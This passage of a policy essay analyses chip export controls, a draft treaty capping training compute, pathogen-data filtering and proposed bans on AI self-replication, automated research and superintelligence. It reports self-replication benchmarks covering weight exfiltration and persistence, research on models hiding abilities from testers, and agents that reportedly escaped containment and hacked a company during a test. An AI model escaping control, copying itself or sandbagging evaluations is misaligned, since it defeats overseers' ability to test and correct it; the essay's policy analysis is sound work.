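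The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. About 750 H100s provide that much. Running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, they could do 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days and 2.4 × 10²⁵ in a year, enough to train a model well beyond DeepSeek-V3. The rule adds together the capacity of data centres that are linked to share work as a single system, but it seems to leave room for a Chinese company to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

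According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts serving such customers. Operators that already serve them have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one, but Congress has not passed it. BIS also now says that some renting has been illegal since 2023, which surprised companies that had relied on its earlier advice.

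### What is known about smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. A 2025 CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the central estimate.

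Such a wide range makes it hard to judge how well the controls work. But the central estimate is much smaller than the 879,000 chips that BIS approved in about six months. If all of them had been delivered, China would have received more chips through that one change in licensing policy than through several years of smuggling at the estimated rate.

Legal renting also reduced the need for smuggling. If the November rule works, more Chinese companies may turn to smugglers, so a rise in seizures would not show that the rule had failed.

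### Why suppliers, transit states and China respond differently

The United States bears part of the cost of its controls through its companies' lost sales. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive replied that total revenue would not suffer because other customers were waiting for the chips. A supplier loses little revenue by withholding chips while demand exceeds supply, but it would lose more if the shortage ended.

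American officials have also disagreed about how much to withhold. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency's own rule.

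Other supplier countries have less say than the United States over export controls. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands restricts their sale to China partly because of American pressure. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, such a state may bear much of the cost of a control while seeing less danger.

Transit states profit from building data centres and gain little by denying China computing power, so the United States has relied on pressure. The November rule requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or parent company is in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The US exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones,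 which gives these governments a commercial reason to resent a rule presented as a security measure.

The United States has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such measures may let Malaysia keep its access to chips without sharing the American view of China.

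China objects to the controls. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), its foreign ministry accuses the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction", or applying its laws to dealings between other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Yet China held back H200s that it was allowed to buy. Its government seems to want Chinese companies to stop depending on a supplier that can cut them off, and each new American restriction strengthens the case for doing so.

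### Why an export control is not a mutual ban

Under the Berne treaty on matches, all members stopped making phosphorus matches. An export control requires no such restraint from the state that imposes it. American companies may use as many chips as they can buy, and the January 2026 rule's stated aim was to maintain the United States' "technological superiority". The controls therefore place no obligations on China and give it no assurance that the United States will limit its own use of chips.

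As the ten-state example with rivalry illustrates, a state might give up a technology if its rivals did the same, but an export control would leave it behind while the rival goes ahead. The state is likely to respond by buying elsewhere, smuggling, renting or building a domestic industry. Export controls can still slow a rival down, which may be worthwhile for the state that uses them, but they do not reduce the danger from that state's own models.

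Export controls on chips could be useful as part of a ban. An excluded state could then get chips by joining the ban and accepting the same limit as its other members. Current American policy does not offer China these terms.

### The draft treaty to cap training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would offer them. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published the draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and either could veto changes to its rules. Its limits on training apply to members and their companies alike:

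| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special permission for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The researchers would rather have banned dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The draft sets a lower limit on further training to cover models that already exist. As of mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many had published the weights, so those models can't be withdrawn, but the limit is meant to prevent major improvements to them.

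The cap would have stopped some widely used models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft sets the cap below these levels to leave a margin for improved training methods, and compares the cap to the Washington Naval Treaty, which required countries to scrap existing ships.

To enforce the cap, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. The owners could keep their chips. Few hobbyists would be affected, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Smaller clusters could remain undeclared because they would be too slow for a banned run. At half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

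Finding all the clusters would be difficult. The researchers expect that intelligence agencies can find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite hard to locate. They set the limit at 16 H100s anyway because many small clusters could add up to a dangerous amount of computing power.

Non-members would face trade restrictions similar to those in the Montreal Protocol. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Members could usually buy AI chips from each other, so China could usually buy American ones. Selling chip-making equipment to another member would require the agreement of both the United States and China, because the buyer might build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

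This offer might attract states that use AI but do not train leading models, since they would give up little and keep their chips. A middle power with its own AI company would give up more and accept limits set mainly by two other countries. If trade restrictions and sanctions failed to stop a project, members could take other action to disrupt it. An outsider could therefore face more than the loss of trade faced by states outside the Montreal Protocol.

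The researchers admit that political support for the agreement does not yet exist. Both leading states would have to prefer a halt to the chance of winning. The November 2026 rule treats the US lead over China as worth protecting, so the United States did not yet prefer a halt.

### Thresholds that trigger duties instead of a ban

Existing laws use training compute more cautiously. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell it. A 2025 California law requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents.

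These thresholds are 10 and 100 times higher than the draft treaty's cap. Mistakes also do less harm under them. If a harmless model crosses the European threshold, its developer has to do extra testing and paperwork, whereas the treaty would prohibit building it without special permission. A dangerous model can fall below the threshold under either kind of rule, but the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its exact compute.

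A government that accepts a duty threshold has therefore accepted much less than a cap. The threshold might still help with a later ban, because officials gain practice in measuring compute and learn which companies to watch. LawAI's argument for imperfect but clear thresholds is stronger for duties than for bans, since a badly placed duty threshold does less harm.

### How better algorithms wear down a fixed cap

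A fixed cap weakens as developers learn to get more from the same amount of compute. The draft cites Ho and colleagues, who estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls about threefold a year. If the yearly gain is *r*, then after *t* years a run at the cap does what the following amount would have done at the start:

10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP

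| Years after the cap begins | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

Four years of threefold annual gains would make the same run 81 times as effective, and sixfold gains would make it 1,296 times as effective. Even at the lower rate, a lawful run would by then match one that uses eight times the computing power of today's European threshold.

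Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the rate of algorithmic progress runs from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which compounds to between 11-fold and roughly 780-fold over four years. Progress also comes in jumps. They credit a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold gain. However, Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured progress came from methods that help large models more than small ones. If that holds in future, a cap on size would slow the progress that weakens it, but it would also give researchers a new reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

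Members can lower the cap. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower it immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. The rule could keep up with steady progress as long as neither country objected.

Lowering the cap on training compute makes it harder to enforce. If training efficiency triples each year, the cap would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years to hold capability constant. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could stay undeclared, could perform that much computation in nine days. The limit on undeclared clusters would therefore also have to fall, to less than a single H100 within three years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which the researchers doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

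For this reason, the draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. The researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check that it has stopped. But a new method can fit in a few pages of mathematics, so a research group is much easier to hide than a data centre. A compute cap restricts a measurable input, but to last more than a few years it also needs a much broader ban on research, which is the hardest part to verify.

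### Keeping dangerous pathogen data out of training

Restrictions on biological data would affect far fewer people, since the tiers proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues leave most such data alone.

Some developers already withhold data from their own models. The makers of Evo 2 did so, as did EvolutionaryScale, which removed viral sequences and listed toxins from the training data of its openly released protein model, ESM3. These choices are voluntary and don't bind other developers. In 2023, a US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. The order did not restrict the data, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

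In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues tested how easily data withheld from a model's training can be put back. They fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting related sequences it had not seen. It could also identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 evade immunity, although the new data included no sequences from that virus. The protection was therefore easy to undo, but the model's ability to identify these mutations was weak, with a score of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

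The effects of filtering may last longer in models that learn from text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. The models did poorly on questions about the removed material but kept their other abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biological threat text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. In 2025, Anthropic reported a smaller effect from filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge falling by 33%, measured relative to chance.

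The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a model that can search the internet might find and use what its developer left out of its training data. The experiments also used fairly small models, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing material from general biology. Filtering seems most useful when the information is hard to find elsewhere, so it also makes sense to restrict new data before publication.

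Governments also have reasons to share pathogen data. The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, adopted in 2025, provides for a system to quickly share pathogen samples and sequences, along with the vaccines and other benefits that result from them. A country that reports an outbreak could reasonably object if rich countries' laboratories kept full access to data that its own scientists could not use. A data ban would probably need an access procedure that such countries trust, and the benefits promised in return for sharing might persuade some of them to join.

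### Substitutes, suppliers and legitimate demand

| | Advanced chips | Training compute | Dangerous pathogen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Chinese chips, larger numbers of weaker chips, rented time | Better algorithms, more computing after training | Other biological data, information supplied in a prompt |
| Supply | Very few companies | Mostly large data centres, plus many small clusters | Few laboratories for the newest data, but countless copies of older data |
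| Legitimate demand | Much of the economy | AI developers in every field | A small part of biology, including vaccine research |

Of these inputs, chips have the most concentrated supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML alone makes the machines needed to produce them. One government can therefore withhold chips without a treaty. CFCs had only eighteen main producers, but restricting them still required a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Its members wanted to end the use of CFCs, whereas the United States wants to keep using the chips it denies to China. The control therefore gives China a strong reason to create a second supply, which gradually weakens the concentration that the control depends on.

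Restricting compute would sacrifice more benefits than restricting either of the other two inputs, because a cap blocks beneficial models along with dangerous ones. Substitutes that did the same job without the harm helped end the use of phosphorus and CFCs, but compute has no such substitute. A better algorithm that avoids a compute cap would still produce the capability the cap was meant to prevent.

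A ban on pathogen data would come closest to the earlier bans that succeeded. Few people need the most sensitive data, and a government could restrict them without slowing the rest of AI. If laboratories in one country withheld such data, they would also gain some protection, because local criminals could not simply download them. The weak point is supply, because no later agreement can recall the copies once a laboratory has published a dataset, so each year of delay leaves less for a ban to cover.

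## Banning an AI capability: self-replication, automated research and superintelligence

Better algorithms can make a cap on computing power less effective, because developers need less of it to build a model with a dangerous capability. A ban on the capability itself avoids this problem, since a model that has the capability breaks the rule however little computing power its developer used to train it.

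But a capability ban needs more rules and institutions than a cap. Someone has to define the capability, devise a test for it and decide what result counts as a violation. Developers need duties that begin before a model acquires the capability, because a violation means that it already exists. Someone other than the developer also has to rule on doubtful cases.

### Taking self-replication through the steps

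Self-replication is one of the easier capabilities to define, but existing definitions differ. The IDAIS scientists would forbid any system that can copy or improve itself without human "approval and assistance". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, gives a similar example that requires only "explicit human authorization". The first wording would require a person to take part in the copying, while the second would let a person give permission and leave the system to do the rest. Both also pair copying with self-improvement, which is much harder to define.

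Any AI agent with the right permissions can easily copy a model, because the weights are a file. The danger is a system that gains access to computers its developer does not control, installs a working copy of itself there and keeps it running when people try to shut it down.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, split that sequence into parts so that it could test each one without letting a model spread. Its RepliBench (2025) has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and staying there. A model's score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. A model that succeeds on 7% of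 single attempts would score 52%, so the result is less alarming than it sounds, though a system that can retry easily may need only one success.

The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to over 60% for two leading models in 2025. The institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it had not seen a model try one unprompted. Those results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

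An average score across the stages of self-replication makes a poor threshold. Suppose replication takes four stages, with success at each independent of the others. A model that succeeds at each stage 60% of the time completes all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). If its success rate at the last stage is only 10%, its average is still 47.5%, but it completes all four about 2% of the time. A regulator would learn more from the model's score on its weakest stage, or from a test of the full sequence in a sealed network. The regulator would also have to specify how much time, money and computing power the model gets, since all three affect the result.

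The rise from 5% to 60% in roughly two years indicates how early the duties have to begin. At that pace, a model family gains about 14 percentage points between tests six months apart, so a warning level set 10 points below the ban could come too late. At the warning level, a developer might have to tighten security around the weights, refrain from publishing them and test more often. Some duties have to apply during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

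The most detailed proposal for the last step, deciding who judges, is a British bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. A version of its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* reached Parliament in September 2026. The bill would let government inspectors test a company's model without the company watching and forbid the company to keep a copy of the test, which should make it harder to train a model to pass. If the Home Secretary reasonably believed that a listed ability was approaching a dangerous level, the government could order the company to stop for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule. Other governments would have no such access to a British laboratory, so an international ban would still need inspectors that rivals trust.

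### Why a clean test result proves little

A single success in testing shows that a model can copy itself onto a new computer without help, but failures are much harder to interpret. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, testers who run 100 trials have a 37% chance of seeing no successes (0.99¹⁰⁰). Once the model is in public use, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 successes.

Running more attempts solves only that problem. The testers may have used clumsy instructions or given the model worse tools than a determined user would have. A user can also fine-tune the model after testing, or connect it to software that did not exist when it was tested.

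The model may also do badly on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden abilities. This is encouraging for testers, who can fine-tune a model before concluding that it lacks an ability. But the researchers knew what they had hidden and had examples of good performance to train on. Such examples may not exist for an ability that no person or model has yet shown.

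A ban can require a developer to show that strong attempts to bring out the banned ability failed by a wide margin, but it can't sensibly require proof that the model lacks the ability. The developer then bears the burden when test results are uncertain. How wide the margin should be is a political choice. A wide margin will keep some harmless models off the market, and the states where those models are made will bear most of the economic loss.

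### Automated research has no natural threshold

Automated AI research worries people because a system that improves AI could help build a better system, which could then do the same. A ban is difficult because AI already helps researchers, and that help can grow in small steps. A model might progress from completing a line of code to writing a program, running an experiment, interpreting the results and proposing the next experiment, with no obvious line between the last two steps.

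A simple calculation shows why a limit on the share of automated work is also hard to set. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*)

| Share of work automated | Research speed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

These are upper limits, because experiments also need computing power and time. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few per cent of the work, but it begins well before people are no longer involved. A rule against full replacement would therefore permit a tenfold increase in speed, while a limit of 50% would forbid much ordinary programming help. Measuring the share would also be contentious, because a developer could count hours, tasks or lines of code and get different answers.

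ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to pursue the goal of AI systems that carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" with "material autonomy". It uses these terms instead of percentages. A system has material autonomy if it influences the aims or methods of the work and no person has approved them before each important stage. Focusing on who is in charge is reasonable, but a project would seem to remain lawful even if a researcher approved fifty plans a day without reading them. The draft's definition of dangerous skills disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but its definition of automated research has no such safeguard.

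Violations are also harder to detect for automated research than for self-replication. An unauthorised copy of a model on a rented server is a violation, but a model writing training code may be doing routine, permitted work.

### The call for red lines and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on international limits, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It called for clear, verifiable lines that would prevent risks everyone finds unacceptable. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, OpenAI's chief scientist and several leading Chinese researchers. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but does not endorse any particular one.

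Some of the examples fit those criteria better than others. One would forbid developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them, and an inspector could test part of this by trying to switch a system off. Another would forbid the uncontrolled release of cyber agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Whether a system crosses that line depends partly on how fast defenders work, so the same system could become unlawful if companies started patching more slowly.

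The campaign suggested that the result by the end of 2026 could be a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by willing ministers to launch them. Either was more modest than the campaign's headline and would have left the enforceable agreement for later.

In December 2026, weeks before the deadline, governments had not concluded an agreement banning any of these capabilities. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty, but it sets general duties on human rights and democracy and does not restrict the technology itself. Governments have agreed positions on particular uses of AI, including the American and Chinese position on nuclear weapons, but these do not limit the capabilities a model may have.

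The campaign says it has talked with diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries. It says the same six dangers came up independently at each workshop, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. Because the campaign convened the workshops, their agreement is limited evidence of what governments would accept. The campaign also counts US Vice President Vance among the political leaders who support binding guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his government's policy. The OPCW has done more practical work. In March 2026 it began listing ways people could misuse AI to make chemical weapons. A list like that could become the basis for a definition and a test, written by people who know the subject.

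### Two bills to ban superintelligence

A month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Bills with the same aim followed in September 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in Britain on the 8th, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced theirs in the United States on the 23rd.

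The British provisions in the table come from ControlAI's draft, which may differ in places from the bill as introduced. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a definition from the introduced bill that is almost identical to the draft's. The American provisions come from the sponsors' summary, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

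| | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Earlier limits | Bans on automated AI research and on improving four "precursor skills" | A pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has set rules |
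| Individuals | Up to life in prison | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Companies | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and destruction of the model | "Corporate death penalty" |
| Abroad | A duty to seek a treaty | A policy of seeking agreements and using export controls |

The British definition depends on what a system could do to the state, so nobody has to measure intelligence to apply it. It might cover systems that few people would call superintelligent, such as a specialised hacking system that could disable police and military networks. The American definition has two alternative tests, the second of which resembles the British one. The first compares a system with people, so somebody has to decide which people, which domains and how many of them make up "most".

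The sponsors had already narrowed that first test. An early September summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely "match" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and a prosecutor could have argued that existing models did so. The earlier wording also covered systems that could easily be modified to have the banned abilities, which would have dealt with fine-tuning, but the later summary leaves this out. ControlAI has also changed its definition. For an earlier amendment by Sobel, its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* described superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability".

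Neither bill is likely to pass. British bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach" and was considering narrower measures on national security. The American bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

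### Whether a ban on superintelligence is narrow

Campaigners call the ban narrow because it would leave every existing use of AI lawful. Sobel told Parliament that AI promised "vast benefits" but that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right", beyond anyone's control. If superintelligence is separate from other AI, a country could give it up and still have AI that diagnoses disease or writes software.

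One objection to banning superintelligence is that developers do not build it separately. They train a general model to be better at many tasks, and nobody knows which improvement would make it superintelligent. The MIRI researchers, who are among the strongest advocates of a ban, agree.

The draft British bill to ban superintelligence could also cover ordinary commercial work. To stop superintelligence before it exists, the bill treats attempts to improve any of four AI skills as helping to develop it. The skills are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case with little human direction. A company that trained an agent to run an online shop by itself would seem to be improving its ability to acquire money. A security firm might train a model to break into networks so that its clients could fix the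 weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Both could face the bill's heaviest penalties, and good intentions are not a defence.

The draft places some limits on ministers, who would have to explain why their precautions went no further than the danger required and match the burden on each developer to the risk. But developers would also have to manage abilities that tend to improve the four skills indirectly. These probably include programming, which is one of the main things people buy AI models for.

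The American bill is broader still in the short term. It combines a ban with a general pause, followed by a licensing system under which developers of advanced systems would need federal approval to deploy them. Its supporters could drop the pause and keep the ban, but they would then need some other way to stop developers from getting close to the banned capability.

A society can set a limit before anyone is able to cross it. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The closest precedent is a British law that since 1990 has barred researchers from growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in 1990, and when two teams came close in 2016, they stopped at 13 days or earlier. The limit was partly arbitrary, but any laboratory can count days. Intelligence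 has no comparable measure, and the embryo researchers were not competing with a rival who might gain power over them by crossing the limit.

Others would slow development without choosing a threshold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Pacing avoids the problem of defining a banned capability and would give testers time to improve their methods. But it needs an agreed speed, which is no easier to calculate than a threshold, and a company can gradually do less than it promised without clearly breaking its promises.

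President Trump rejects any slowing of AI development. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He had ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so he may have meant AI in general. A June executive order lets developers choose whether to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

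### What companies did when they reached their own lines

Some capability thresholds that AI companies had set for themselves came into force in 2026. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

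On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In August, the company had paused some of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

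The threshold led OpenAI to take precautions, whereas a capability ban would have forbidden the model. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the process that found the model had crossed it and decided that its own safeguards were good enough, all while it had a valuable product waiting for release. The restrictions on the public version also don't remove the capability, so anyone who gets past them or steals the weights could still use it. Later that month, according to Reuters, the company shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI evidently does hold products back sometimes, at least when a fault might embarrass the company as well as endanger others.

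In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models outgrew its safeguards, but it changed this rule before it had to apply it in full. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped the commitment in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This position is much like that of the American match makers, who would have given up white phosphorus if their competitors had done so too. Amodei's later call for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with it.

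When they announced their bill, the sponsors claimed that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to honour such promises (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). That claim is too strong, given OpenAI's pauses in August. The better argument for legislation is that each company kept its promises only while competition allowed. A law that applied to every American developer would reduce that competitive pressure, but it would not remove the pressure from China.

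### Which states would gain from a capability ban

Bans on the three capabilities would divide states differently. States would give up almost nothing by banning unauthorised self-replication. Customers want models that run on many computers at once, but a person can arrange the copying and get nearly all the same benefit. The closest parallel is the ban on blinding lasers. States with leading developers could accept a ban on self-replication if it allowed ordinary copying and required little inspection. Because the ban would prohibit so little that developers want to do, it might change little beyond requiring them to test their models.

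Automated research is more like the submarine, because it does something valuable that nothing else can do as quickly. A state that gave it up while a rival continued might fall behind permanently. The United States and China have the most to lose, and each would want to inspect the other's laboratories before agreeing to a ban. Smaller states with no leading developer would give up little and gain some protection from a technology they do not control. They therefore have reason to support a ban, but their support would not restrain the leading laboratories.

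Britain is somewhere between these groups. It has a strong testing institute and part of Google DeepMind, and a ban of its own would put that research at risk while leaving foreign developers free. ControlAI's draft applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, so a company could move the work elsewhere. The argument for going first is that other countries might follow. Sobel points out that Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants AI safety on the agenda. The government prefers to study the danger for now. In December 2025 a minister told Parliament, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that there was considerable uncertainty about it.

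A state's interest in banning superintelligence depends mostly on whether its leaders think anyone could control it. If they think nobody could, building it first would bring no advantage, and they would have only their rivals' projects to fear. In the ten-state example, a ban could then hold if every state joined and could check on the others. If they think the first owner could control it, they would see it as the most valuable weapon ever made, and abstaining would not be worthwhile without heavy penalties, even if every state joined. Two governments could therefore agree on how great the danger is and still disagree about a ban. A country well behind in the race has another reason to support a ban, because it would lose little by stopping and could prevent a rival from winning.

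## Banning an AI use: autonomous weapons, nuclear launch and prohibited civilian practices

A ban on a use leaves the capability behind it lawful. Software that steers a drone to a target can also steer one to a stranded climber, and an army that gave up using it for attacks could still use it for rescues. States therefore give up less than they would under a ban on the capability. But whoever holds the system can break the rule at any time, so others have to monitor how they use it.

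By December 2026, states had accepted bans on particular uses of AI in very different forms. They had agreed only to draft a text on autonomous weapons. The United States and China had both said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the United States had voted against a UN resolution on the subject. The European Union had banned several civilian AI practices by law and could fine companies that engaged in them.

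### The two-tier proposal for autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place within the CCW, the convention behind the blinding-laser ban. Its 128 members decide by consensus. A group of government experts has been working on a definition. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes weapons and other components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

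This definition covers some old weapons. Warships have long carried guns that, once a sailor switches them to automatic, shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for approval, because a person would be too slow. Few navies would accept a ban on all such systems. Most proposals therefore have two tiers. The first forbids autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The second permits the rest but limits, for example, the types of target they may attack and where and how long they may operate.

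Governments disagree mostly about the first tier. Its narrowest version would forbid weapons that troops cannot aim at military targets or whose effects they cannot limit. The laws of war already forbid these, so the rule would add little except clarity about a new technology. The ICRC wants to ban weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons designed or used to target people directly, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. An autonomous gun that fired only at soldiers in an empty desert might well be lawful today, so the second ban would take away an option that armies may now have. Military powers therefore have more reason to refuse it than the narrowest version.

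A definition can also be so narrow that the first tier covers almost no weapons. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its position paper counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and adding an off switch would exempt it from the ban.

### What the experts agreed and what they cut

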